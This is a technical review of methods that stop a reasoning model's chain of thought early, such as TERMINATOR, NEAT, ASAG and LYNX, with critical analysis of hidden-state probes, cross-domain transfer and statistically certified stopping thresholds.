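TERMINATOR, by Nagle and colleagues, requires no forecast. It classifies each token in the trace as coming before or after first arrival.

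To train such a classifier, the researchers had to find the first arrival in tens of thousands of traces. Searching for the answer's text doesn't work well. The number 42 can turn up in an unrelated calculation, x² can appear as x\*\*2, and a Python function may be scattered line by line through the reasoning. Nagle and colleagues instead used a second reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, in a four-step procedure:

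1. The second model extracts the final answer from the response.
2. It quotes a passage from the trace that ends where the reasoning first yields that answer.
3. It checks that the passage contains the answer. If not, it tries again with a list of the passages it has already rejected.
4. Software locates the passage in the trace and records the position of its last token.

The 36,933 problems came from old AIME competitions, MATH, the programming collection OpenCoder-SFT and the science collection OpenScience. Each tested model wrote three traces per problem, about 110,000 in total. For Qwen3-8B, the procedure found a position in 74.8% of the traces, and the researchers dropped the rest. The dropped traces had a median length of 5,691 tokens, compared with 3,037 for those they kept. The training data therefore contains relatively few of the long, winding traces in which it is hardest to know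 when to stop.

Nagle and colleagues checked the labels in two ways. They read 30 traces on AIME 2025 and GPQA and found a derivation of the answer before the labelled position in 29. They also cut traces at different points and found that accuracy stayed flat after the labelled position. Both checks would detect labels that come too early, but they are much less sensitive to labels that come too late, because a later restatement of the answer also follows a derivation and accuracy is also flat after it.

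Reasoning traces change around the point where the answer first appears. On average, the model's confidence in its next token peaks there and then drops sharply, as the model starts generating doubts about what it has just written. Its word choice also changes, in ways that vary by subject. The word "alternatively" was more frequent after the answer than before it in 80.4% of MATH traces, but in only 19.2% of programming traces. A classifier could use the hidden states to detect these wording patterns without detecting that the reasoning is sufficient.

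### One layer and a vote

The classifier takes the reasoning model's last-layer hidden states as input. It consists of one extra transformer layer, initialized as a copy of the model's final layer, and a linear output.

The extra layer can combine information from the whole trace so far. Small networks that read one token at a time scored 10–17% lower on macro-F1, a measure of classification quality that counts both classes equally. Goodfire's probes for the final choice also worked far better when they combined many tokens. Much of the information about arrival therefore seems to be spread across the trace, and a simple linear probe on the latest token would miss it.

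At each token, the classifier outputs a probability. The software forces the model to stop thinking once that probability has exceeded 0.7 for at least six of the last ten tokens. The full classifier was right about 93% of the time on held-out data, an average of about 0.7 errors per ten tokens. If errors were independent, the chance of six or more errors in a given ten-token window would be about 2 in 100,000.

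The votes aren't independent. The predicted probability usually rises once and then stays high, so one premature vote tends to be followed by more. In tests, changing the window size made little difference. Voting filters out isolated mistakes but gives little protection when the classifier misjudges a whole passage.

### What TERMINATOR saved

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with a classifier trained on all four sources. "All tokens saved" compares total token use. The last column averages the percentage saved in each trace, as does the paper's headline figure of 14–55%. This average is higher than "All tokens saved" because it weights short and long traces equally.

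| Benchmark | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, TERMINATOR | All tokens saved | Average saving per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91.1% | 90.7% | 51.9% | 54.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 74.4% | 69.4% | 24.3% | 29.3% |
| HumanEval | 94.9% | 95.7% | 28.4% | 30.1% |
| GPQA | 58.0% | 55.7% | 12.2% | 14.3% |

The classifier's timing explains much of this pattern. On MATH-500, the answer arrived within the first 70% of the trace in 93% of cases, and TERMINATOR typically stopped six or seven tokens later (the vote allows no fewer than six). Detection was weakest on the harder benchmarks, AIME 2025 and GPQA. On AIME, the usual error was stopping too soon. The answer arrived in the last fifth of the trace in 34% of cases, and in those cases TERMINATOR typically stopped before reaching it, which probably accounts for some of the lost accuracy. On GPQA, it usually stopped too late, and much too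 late when the answer had arrived early.

The other models showed similar savings but varied more in accuracy. Average accuracy over the four benchmarks fell by about two points for Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, and by about six for Ministral-3-8B, which lost more than ten points on AIME 2025.

In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, no competing method beat TERMINATOR on both accuracy and savings. The competitors included DEER, Dynasor and the linear probes from *Thought calibration*. But Nagle and colleagues trained TERMINATOR on data resembling each of the four benchmarks, and the linear probes on a single separate dataset. These results show that one classifier can work across several subjects it has been trained on. They tested transfer separately, by training on one source at a time.

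Nagle and colleagues also argue that the classifier has to make a prediction at every token. A version that could stop only at paragraph breaks saved far more tokens than TERMINATOR, 75.9% per trace, but its average accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 77.9% for TERMINATOR. The coarser checkpoints are unlikely to be the main reason for the lower accuracy, because this version was evidently stopping almost at once. On MATH-500 and GPQA, it scored within one point of Qwen3-8B with no thinking and used a similar share of the original tokens. Both versions used a threshold of 0.7, and a higher one for the paragraph-break version might have fixed much of the problem.

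The extra layer reduced Qwen3-8B's generation speed by 10.8%, but the traces were so much shorter that the average response took 14.1 seconds instead of 32.7 on a sample of MATH-500 questions run one at a time. Producing the traces and labels for one model took about 1,400 GPU-hours, and a different model family would probably need its own classifier. The method also requires the answer to appear in the trace, which may not happen in open-ended writing.

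### A linear gate after each sentence

Datta and colleagues tested a much simpler classifier, a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of each sentence. They trained it to recognise whether the trial answer had already changed for the last time, which required trial answers to label the training data, but the stopping rule runs without them. They call this rule a gate, and compared it with a random gate that draws a number between 0 and 1 after each sentence and stops if the number exceeds a threshold.

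They trained one probe for each kind of task and a generic probe on the training data from all tasks. The tasks included answering multiple-choice and numerical questions, choosing a software tool and writing a search query. The table shows how many points of accuracy Qwen3-4B lost at the settings closest to 500 and 1,000 tokens saved, with the actual savings in brackets.

| Questions | Gate | Loss near 500 tokens | Loss near 1,000 tokens |
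|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Random | 4.5 (513) | 10.4 (976) |
| Multiple choice | Task-specific probe | 1.4 (483) | 8.8 (1,009) |
| Multiple choice | Generic probe | 2.0 (533) | 10.6 (1,025) |
| Numerical | Random | No setting nearby | 21.8 (952) |
| Numerical | Task-specific probe | 0.0 (254) | 9.0 (1,064) |
| Numerical | Generic probe | 1.3 (502) | 19.2 (1,048) |

At modest savings, the probes clearly beat random stopping. But when the generic probe saved about 1,000 tokens on multiple-choice questions, where the average trace is about 1,280 tokens long, it did no better than chance. On numerical questions, the paper's text reports that the generic probe lost roughly 4% in accuracy for 1,000 tokens saved, but the detailed results show a loss of 7.7 points at 861 tokens and 19.2 at 1,048. The numerical losses are all multiples of 1/78, which suggests a test set of only 78 questions.

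With Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, the task-specific probe saved 47.5% of tokens for a loss of 1.0 point, while the generic probe saved only 24.0% for a loss of 1.5. Datta and colleagues still conclude that the generic probe closely matches the task-specific ones, and take this as a sign of a universal structure. But the generic probe had seen examples of every task, so even a close match wouldn't show that it could work on a new task.

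### Neurons that precede stopping

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NEAT*, avoid training a classifier. They look for individual neurons, the units inside a model's feed-forward blocks, that become active when the model is about to end its reasoning. They score a neuron v by how much it raises the log-probability of the end-of-thinking marker:

importance of v = log p(marker with v) − log p(marker without v).

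The method selects neurons that score highly in many traces on MATH training problems and are active mainly towards the end of those traces. Their average activations when the model stops serve as a reference pattern.

As the model reasons on a new question, the software compares the neurons' current activations with this pattern in direction and strength. If the match is close, the software makes the model stop reasoning. If the match is moderate, the software lets the model continue but blocks words that typically begin a new round of checking. Otherwise the software does nothing.

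NEAT doesn't require known correct answers, but it also doesn't target the point where the model has reasoned enough. Its reference pattern comes from points where the model stopped by itself, often long after it had the answer. In the experiments on Qwen3-1.7B's termination circuit, the marker's score could stay low long after trial answers had become correct and stable. A rule based on signs of imminent stopping may therefore miss much of the surplus reasoning.

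NEAT's savings were moderate and unusually even across subjects. With Qwen3-8B, it saved 24.0% of tokens on MATH-500 and 17.8% on GPQA-Diamond, and accuracy rose slightly on both. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it saved 28.2% and 23.9%, and accuracy fell by about one point on each. The neurons came from mathematics traces, so the science results are modest evidence of transfer.

An older rule called CGRS also blocks words such as "Wait", but does so when the model is confident in a trial answer. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, CGRS saved 30.8% of Qwen3-8B's tokens on GPQA-Diamond, compared with NEAT's 17.8%, with slightly higher accuracy. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same benchmark, CGRS saved only 5.9% and lost 9.7 points of accuracy. Neuron activations were the more dependable signal across models, but a trial answer worked better for some models, even in science.

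### Attention as a second opinion

A model uses attention to weigh earlier tokens when it processes a new one. In *Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) use the distribution of these weights to judge the state of the reasoning. Their method, ASAG, is based on the idea that attention is spread widely while the model explores and narrows once it settles on an answer.

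According to the website Paper Notes' summary of *Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help*, ASAG measures this spread as entropy, summed over the last four layers. At each "wait" or similar word, it compares the entropy H with its value H₁ at the first such word:

ΔH = (H − H₁) / H₁.

After the first checkpoint, ASAG forces an exit only if ΔH is below a threshold and the model is confident in a trial answer. To get that answer, the software inserts "Final Answer" into the trace, as other rules do. ASAG therefore still depends on answer prompts, which hidden states were supposed to make unnecessary.

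On Qwen3-8B, ASAG cut token use by nearly 40% across nine benchmarks and raised average accuracy by 3.2%, according to the abstract of *Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help*. It's unclear how much of this comes from the attention signal, because ASAG also intervenes in the model's reasoning. When entropy has fallen but confidence is low, it shifts the model's token probabilities towards its trial answer. When the model seems stuck, it inserts a sentence saying that the reasoning is wrong and the model should try a different approach. Either intervention could change the model's answers even if ASAG were no better at deciding when to stop.

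## Whether the signal carries over between domains

SpecExit and TERMINATOR both saved tokens in mathematics, code and science. This alone doesn't show that hidden states encode in the same way across subjects whether a model has reasoned enough, because "generalisation" can refer to three different claims. The weakest is that one classifier works in several domains after training on examples from all of them, which it could do by learning a separate cue for each. A stronger claim is that a probe trained in one domain also ranks cases correctly in another, so its AUC stays high there. The strongest is that its probabilities stay accurate too, so its calibration error stays low.

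| Experiment | Training data | Test data | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecExit | Not named | Mathematics, code, science | Unclear |
| TERMINATOR, main results | Mathematics, code, science | The same subjects | Joint training |
| Generic gate of Datta and colleagues | All of their tasks | The same tasks | Joint training |
| Probes of Zhang and colleagues | One dataset | Other datasets | Ranking and calibration, separately |
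| TERMINATOR, one dataset at a time | One dataset | All four benchmarks | Ranking and calibration, combined |

In SpecExit, Yang and colleagues explain how they labelled the training data but not which questions it contains. They say only that they trained EAGLE3, their speculative decoding baseline, on the same dataset. The savings on GPQA-Diamond would be good evidence of transfer if the dataset contained only mathematics, but if it also contained science, they would show only that joint training works. Without knowing what the dataset contained, we can't count SpecExit's results as evidence of transfer.

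### Between mathematics and logic

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer by running each of the probes they had trained on GSM8K, MATH and KnowLogic, unchanged, on the other datasets. The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with AUC first and calibration error second. The AIME probe has results only for its own dataset, because the researchers didn't test it on the others.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
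|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |
| AIME | – | – | 0.80 / 0.10 | – |

The logic probe ranks mathematical answers well, but the mathematics probes seem to do badly on logic. A low AUC in a new domain may mean that the probe learned a cue that doesn't work there, or that the hidden states there contain little for any probe to find. The second may be true of KnowLogic, where even the probe trained on logic reaches an AUC of only 0.67.

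A transferred probe can have a low AUC because it transfers poorly or because the signal in the new domain is weaker. Comparing its gain over the 0.5 expected from guessing with that of the domain's own probe separates the two causes. On KnowLogic, the MATH probe gains 0.13 and the logic probe 0.17, so the MATH probe achieves 76% of the logic probe's gain. On MATH, the logic probe achieves 71% of the MATH probe's gain. Transfer between these two datasets is therefore about equally good in both directions, and the lower AUC on logic mostly reflects a weaker signal there. The GSM8K probe achieves only 35% of the logic probe's gain on logic, which is a failure to transfer.

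How well a probe performs on the domain it was trained on is only a rough measure of how much signal there is in that domain. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself.

The AUCs in the AIME column are especially uncertain because they are based on 323 intermediate answers from only 30 problems, and only about 40 of those answers are correct. The logic probe's AUC of 0.81 is no real improvement on the AIME probe's 0.80, and may not be one on the MATH probe's 0.76.

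Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with five other models. The new figures for probes tested on the dataset they were trained on are identical for every model and sometimes contradict the paper's main results, which suggests a copying error. The next table therefore shows only the AUC of transferred probes.

| Model | GSM8K to logic | MATH to logic | Logic to GSM8K | Logic to MATH | Logic to AIME |
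|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

All 25 values are above 0.5, and transfer from logic to MATH is strong in every model, but transfer can be poor even within mathematics. With QwQ-32B, the MATH probe reaches 0.76 on logic but only 0.55 on GSM8K. The logic probe also does poorly on GSM8K, so this model's hidden states may contain little information about which of its GSM8K answers are correct.

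Zhang and colleagues conclude that their probe doesn't "stably generalize" from logic to mathematics. This conclusion is too pessimistic about the probe's ranking ability, but it fits the calibration results.

### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the logic probe's calibration error rises from 0.07 on logic to between 0.17 and 0.31 on mathematics. A simple shift in the hidden states could cause this without affecting the ranking. Suppose every hidden state in the new domain differs from its counterpart in the old one by the same vector d. Before the final squeeze into a probability, a linear probe's score becomes

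w · (h + d) + b = (w · h + b) + w · d.

Every answer's score changes by the same amount, w · d. The order and the AUC stay the same, but the probabilities all become too high or all become too low. Hidden states do differ by domain. When Zhang and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions, logic and mathematics formed visibly separate groups.

The share of correct answers also matters. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 77% of the MATH training answers were correct, compared with about 12% of the AIME test answers. Suppose the MATH probe gives an answer a probability of 0.85, or odds of 5.7 to 1, and the two datasets differ only in their shares of correct answers. The correct odds on AIME are then

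5.7 × (0.12/0.88) / (0.77/0.23) ≈ 0.23,

which is a probability of 19%. An answer that the probe rates as very likely right would be right about one time in five.

The results for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fit this explanation. Only 21% of its logic training answers were correct, compared with 64% on GSM8K and 68% on MATH, and the logic probe's calibration error was 0.36 on GSM8K and 0.34 on MATH. On AIME, where 26% of the training answers were correct, the error was only 0.05. But the share of correct answers is only part of the explanation, because R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had nearly as large a difference in that share between logic and mathematics, yet its logic probe's calibration error was only 0.07 on GSM8K and 0.10 on MATH.

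### TERMINATOR trained on one dataset at a time

Using Qwen3-8B, Nagle and colleagues trained a separate TERMINATOR classifier on each of their four data sources and ran each one on all four benchmarks. The table compares the classifier trained on the matching source with the one trained on all four sources. "Kept" is the average share of each trace that remained.

| Benchmark | Matching source: accuracy | Matching source: kept | All sources: accuracy | All sources: kept |
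|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91% | 47% | 91% | 45% |
| AIME 2025 | 66% | 70% | 69% | 71% |
| HumanEval | 96% | 67% | 96% | 70% |
| GPQA | 55% | 82% | 56% | 86% |

Nagle and colleagues found that classifiers gave the best savings when the training and test domains matched, and often stopped later on unfamiliar material. On GPQA, the classifier trained on code kept 96% of the average reasoning trace, so it saved almost nothing. The model answered more accurately with it than with the classifier trained on science, but a model that completes nearly all its reasoning should score about as well as it does with full reasoning.

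Transfer from mathematics to code was much better. On HumanEval, the classifier trained on MATH kept 67% of the average trace and reached 95% accuracy, nearly the same as the classifier trained on code. One reason may be that the model's confidence peaks at first arrival in all four data sources, including code.

A late exit wastes tokens but rarely loses a correct answer, so this failure is fairly safe. Its cause is harder to identify because every classifier used the same threshold of 0.7. On GPQA, the code classifier's probabilities may not separate positions where the model has reached the answer from those where it hasn't, or they may rank the positions correctly but all be too low. A lower threshold would help only in the second case, and accuracy and savings at a single threshold don't show which case applies.

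If all subjects shared one signal, adding data from other subjects should help most where a classifier has little data of its own. AIME supplied about 1,700 of the roughly 82,500 usable traces in the combined set. Training on the combined set instead of AIME alone raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by three points, or roughly one question out of 30, but saved slightly less reasoning. This is weak evidence that the subjects share a signal, especially since much of the extra data was also mathematics.

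*Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) tested a larger change of task. The researchers trained stopping probes on OLMo 3's mathematical reasoning and applied them unchanged to an agent that thinks before each action in two simulated environments, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (science experiments). They conclude that one mathematics probe works for both kinds of problem. But they chose the stopping settings using projected token savings on sample tasks from the new environments. The experiment therefore tests whether the signal remains useful after that adjustment, not whether the probe's probabilities remain accurate.

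*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tested whether a probe that decides when a model should abandon a problem transfers between mathematics datasets. A probe trained on GSM8K did almost as well on the much harder OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer in the other direction was slightly worse, but both transferred probes beat all the baselines.

### One direction for correctness or several

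A linear probe measures hidden states along a single direction, given by its weights w. If models represent correctness the same way across tasks, probes trained on different tasks should learn similar directions. Most research on this question uses short answers from models that don't produce long reasoning traces, so it is only indirect evidence about when to stop reasoning.

Early results were encouraging. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found directions that separated true from false statements across datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether wording alone could explain this. In one test, a classifier that used only word patterns was trained on statements about cities and their negations, then tested on negated statements about Spanish–English translations. It scored 0.50, no better than guessing, while the original probes scored 0.96 and 0.99.

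Later work found more failures of transfer. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on three language models' answers to questions from seven datasets. Probes for general-knowledge questions worked on one another's datasets, but those for biology and mathematics transferred poorly to other subjects. Training on every dataset except the target didn't solve the problem. Probes trained on all the datasets, including the target, performed only slightly worse than specialised probes.

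Azizian and colleagues also compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal (perpendicular) ones. They describe most pairs as nearly orthogonal because their similarity was below 0.5. That is a loose standard. A similarity of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of their main model would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Similarity explained only 35% of the variation in how much performance dropped under transfer.

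A direction learned in one domain can transfer to another even if the two domains' directions are not similar. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 questions from ARC-Challenge to find a direction that separates correct answers from wrong ones, then used it to choose among answer options on other tests. With Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this direction was almost perpendicular to one learned from biology questions, yet it raised accuracy on biology by 20.4 points over choosing the most probable answer. The biology direction gave no improvement, but it came from at most 30 examples and may have been a poor estimate. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, the ARC direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points in all three models tested.

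Training on several datasets may make a probe more general. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on science questions, commonsense questions and factual claims. The average AUC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model. When they trained on several datasets and tested on one they had left out, the average rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for five instruction-tuned models but barely improved for three small GPT-2 models.

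This conflicts with what Azizian and colleagues found. The studies differ in two ways that may matter: Cho and colleagues used answers supplied by the datasets instead of ones the model had written, and they didn't include mathematics. But the absence of mathematics can't fully explain the disagreement, because Azizian and colleagues saw large drops even on general-knowledge questions.

Cho and colleagues' probes trained on TruthfulQA did even worse on HaluEval, with AUCs of 0.18 to 0.47, although a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. A probe with an AUC of 0.18 ranks a wrong answer above a correct one in 82% of pairs, so it had probably learned a cue that accompanies correct answers in TruthfulQA and wrong ones in HaluEval.

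The broadest comparison, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), covers 25 reasoning tasks. It used probes to separate "recovering" from "failed" hidden states in written reasoning, and tested each task's probe on all the other tasks. In both models, transfer was better than chance in 587 of 600 task pairs, though usually modest. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC was 0.71 between tasks that required the same type of reasoning and 0.65 between tasks that required different types.

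Probes trained on arithmetic scored only 0.55 to 0.60 on other types of reasoning, while probes trained on logical, temporal, spatial, causal or linguistic tasks scored 0.62 to 0.75 on one another's tasks. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found a similar divide when predicting success from the question alone. A direction learned from trivia worked on other knowledge questions but did poorly on mathematical reasoning.

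How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared correctness probes with a baseline that always guesses the more common label. When transferred, the probe for a Llama model kept 81% of its advantage over this baseline, while the probes for a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than the baseline on average. So success with one model is weak evidence that the method will transfer in another.

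### Why transfer succeeds or fails

If reasoning models train on less logic than mathematics, that could explain why the signal is weak in logic traces. It would not explain why a probe that works in one domain fails in another where the signal is strong.

Answer format is a more direct explanation. Armstrong and colleagues used their ARC direction to choose among five answers that a model had written to each trivia question. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for always picking a correct answer when there was one. The questions still tested factual knowledge, but the answers were now full sentences instead of short options. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the result to this change, although the wrong answers were now also the model's own mistakes, which may be harder to detect.

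The signal sometimes carries over despite a change of format. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes trained on bare arithmetic detected errors in GSM8K reasoning steps with up to 85% accuracy. TERMINATOR also transferred well from mathematical expressions to Python functions.

Trace length might matter too. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the stretch of reasoning before each intermediate answer averaged 328 tokens on GSM8K, 615 on MATH, 1,080 on KnowLogic and 1,652 on AIME. The closer a dataset was to AIME in length, the better the probe trained on it did on AIME. But this pattern doesn't hold in other models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, where the logic probe did worst on AIME. Length also can't explain why TERMINATOR failed to carry over from code to science. The science training traces were even shorter than the code traces, yet the classifier trained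 on science stopped earlier on GPQA.

The comparison of 25 tasks suggests that the signal is partly shared between tasks and partly specific to each one. If each task had an entirely separate encoding, most transferred probes would do no better than chance, which the comparison did not find. A partly shared signal would also explain why training on several datasets can help, since a probe can't then rely on cues that work in only one of them.

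However, the tasks may share only difficulty, since hard questions lead to more wrong answers in both logic and mathematics. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) gives some support for this in mathematics, where probes on other models' hidden states predicted a model's success about as well as probes on its own. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states were more informative. Much of that signal seemed to come from familiar concepts, because the question's words without their structure recovered 54–75% of the probe's advantage over guessing. Probes may therefore transfer badly between facts and mathematics because factual probes detect familiarity while mathematical probes detect difficulty.

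In Cho and colleagues' training data, every TruthfulQA question appears with both correct and incorrect answers, so a probe cannot use the question's difficulty to tell them apart. Probes trained on this dataset alone transferred poorly, as expected if difficulty accounts for much of the transfer in other studies. The comparison is indirect because the tasks and models also differ. A direct test would apply Zhang and colleagues' logic probe to mathematics and compare its scores only between answers to the same question.

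## Whether a threshold keeps its error rate on a new task

The fourth premise is that a threshold's error rate stays the same on a new task, or at least stays within the limit chosen for the first task. This needs a separate test from ranking, because a probe can rank answers well on a new task even when its probabilities are wrong.

### How to certify a threshold

The obvious way to set a threshold is to try several on a sample of questions and take the cheapest one with an acceptable error rate. This favours thresholds that were lucky on the sample. Learn then Test, a procedure that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes each threshold pass a statistical test first. Dong and colleagues apply it in five steps:

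1. Choose the error to control and a limit for it, such as a lost-correct risk of at most 5%.
2. Set aside n calibration questions with known answers that played no part in training the rule.
3. Run the most cautious threshold on them and count the lost questions, k. If the true risk were 5%, the chance of losing k or fewer would be p = Pr[Bin(n, 0.05) ≤ k], where Bin is the binomial distribution. The threshold passes if p is at most 0.05.
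4. Test the next, slightly bolder threshold in the same way, and stop testing at the first failure.
5. Use whichever passing threshold costs the fewest tokens.

In step 4, researchers test the thresholds in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can therefore pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. If researchers tested 100 thresholds separately, several unsafe ones might pass by luck.

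The resulting guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, every threshold that passes loses at most 5% of questions. The 5% limit applies to the average over questions, not to any single answer. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration questions and later questions are drawn independently from the same distribution.

The smallest useful calibration set follows from the formula for p. Suppose a threshold loses no calibration question at all. If its true risk were 5%, each question would have a 95% chance of not being a loss, so the chance of seeing no loss in n questions would be 0.95ⁿ. Passing therefore requires

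0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

A threshold that loses no questions needs at least 59 to pass the test. If its true error rate were 5%, the chance of losing none would be 0.0485 with 59 questions, just under the 0.05 limit, and 0.0510 with 58. A threshold that loses one question needs 93. With 660 calibration questions, a threshold can lose at most 23, or 3.5%, which is why certified thresholds usually have error rates below the 5% target.

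Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder, general bound that doesn't take into account how rare losses are, needs 600 questions without a loss to certify the same guarantee. Only GSM8K had that many calibration questions in Dong and colleagues' experiments, and using this bound cut the average saving of their learned rule from 22.7% to 0.9%.

Some of the methods below draw on conformal prediction, an older technique that produces a set of possible answers for each new question, large enough to contain the right one in, say, 95% of cases. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) distinguishes it from two related methods, conformal risk control and Learn then Test. Conformal risk control extends the idea to other kinds of loss. It limits the average loss over all the calibration samples one might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still yield a threshold whose loss exceeds the limit. Learn then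 Test certifies candidate rules and limits how often that happens. None of the three methods keeps its guarantee if the new questions differ from the calibration questions in ways that affect the loss.

### Certified probes

Wu and colleagues were early to apply Learn then Test to hidden states. They used s1K-1.1, a collection of 1,000 difficult mathematics and science questions. They trained linear probes on 500 questions, set thresholds on 450 and tested on the remaining 50. For each reasoning step, the probe's input is the average last-layer hidden state, compressed to 256 numbers. The stopping rule smooths the probe's output over ten steps.

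On the 50 test questions, the rules cut reasoning tokens by up to 60% with little effect on accuracy. The researchers then used the probes for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500 with the same thresholds. The saving fell to at most 20%, and the rules matched a static budget on MATH-500 and beat it on the other two benchmarks. The probe for "same as full reasoning" generally kept the accuracy loss within the chosen limit, but the probe for "correct now" did not.

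This supports the fourth premise, but the test was mild. The calibration questions already included science, and they were hard. The limits ranged from 5% to 50%, and the published procedure uses the same number for the limit and for the permitted chance of exceeding it, so a 30% limit comes with only 70% confidence. The guarantee also applies to the procedure's loss rather than to accuracy. This loss is the gap between the probe's probability and the outcome, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1 if the answer matches the final one and 0.9 if it doesn't. Wu and colleagues limit the guarantee to applications that resemble the calibration data.

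### One mathematics threshold for every task

*LYNX* (2025) trains and calibrates one probe per model on the MATH dataset, then reuses both the probe and its threshold on other benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The probe is a small network that reads hidden states from three layers whenever the model writes a cue such as "hmm" or "wait". It is trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly if forced to stop reasoning at that cue.

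The published algorithm doesn't provide the "distribution-free control over premature exits" claimed in the abstract. It sets the threshold using only the calibration cues where a forced exit gave the correct answer. At a confidence level of 95%, it picks the score that 95% of those cues reach. This limits how often the rule misses a correct exit, but not how often it exits with a wrong answer, which depends on how many of the other cues reach the same score.

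The algorithm as written also conflicts with the results, because a higher confidence level would lower the threshold and save more tokens, but in the experiments it saved fewer. The experiments may instead have used a threshold set on the incorrect cues, which would limit premature exits.

Even that version would apply to each cue separately, so the error rate per question could be far higher than the rate per cue. Suppose a trace contains ten cues before the model has the right answer, and the rule has a 5% chance of stopping at each. If those chances were independent, the rule would stop too early in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of such traces.

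What remains is what happened in the tests. The table shows accuracy with QwQ-32B, with the tokens saved in brackets.

| Benchmark | Full reasoning | Confidence level 95% | Confidence level 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.2% | 93.7% (26%) | 84.1% (58%) |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 90.8% (22%) | 79.8% (50%) |
| AMC 2023 | 90.0% | 82.5% (26%) | 60.0% (55%) |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 63.3% (19%) | 46.7% (41%) |
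| CommonsenseQA | 84.6% | 84.9% (25%) | 84.4% (61%) |

At 95%, the threshold worked well on MATH-500, the benchmark closest to the calibration data, and less well on two harder competitions, AMC and AIME. Those tests are small, with 40 and 30 questions, and the losses were three questions on AMC and two on AIME. At 70%, the losses were 12 questions on AMC and 7 on AIME, which is too many to be chance.

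CommonsenseQA is the only test outside mathematics. Accuracy hardly changed at any confidence level, even when 61% of the tokens were cut, so the model probably needed little of its reasoning. Almost any stopping rule might have done as well, and *LYNX* doesn't compare its rule with a static token budget. These results are therefore weak evidence that a mathematics threshold works for other subjects.

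Some of the gains on smaller models also come from a weak baseline. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B used nearly all of its 13,000-token limit and often ran out before answering. Early exits raised its accuracy from 65.0% to 85.5%, mostly because more of its attempts reached an answer. The gain of "up to 12 points" on MATH-500 with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a relative change, since accuracy rose 8.2 points, from 68.0% to 76.2%.

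The paper acknowledges that its guarantee assumes the calibration data are similar to the deployment data. For applications that need a stricter guarantee, it recommends recalibrating on a small sample of the new task, which a transferable threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

### A second threshold for hopeless questions

Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, add a threshold for giving up. The upper threshold stops the model when a signal such as its confidence is high enough. The lower one stops it when confidence isn't rising fast enough to suggest that it will solve the problem. The lower threshold rises with the number of tokens used, ω:

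lower threshold = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−c(ω − sB))),

where B is the maximum number of tokens, l and u are the lowest and highest values, c sets how steeply the curve rises, and s sets where. With s at 0.5, the curve is halfway up when the model has used half of its tokens.

The upper threshold's error is the share of questions on which the rule stops with a wrong answer, including questions that full reasoning would also get wrong. For the lower threshold, giving up on a question counts as a larger error the more often the model would have had the right answer at later checkpoints. The method adds a safety margin to the error observed on the calibration questions to allow for chance, and accepts a threshold only if the total is within the limit.

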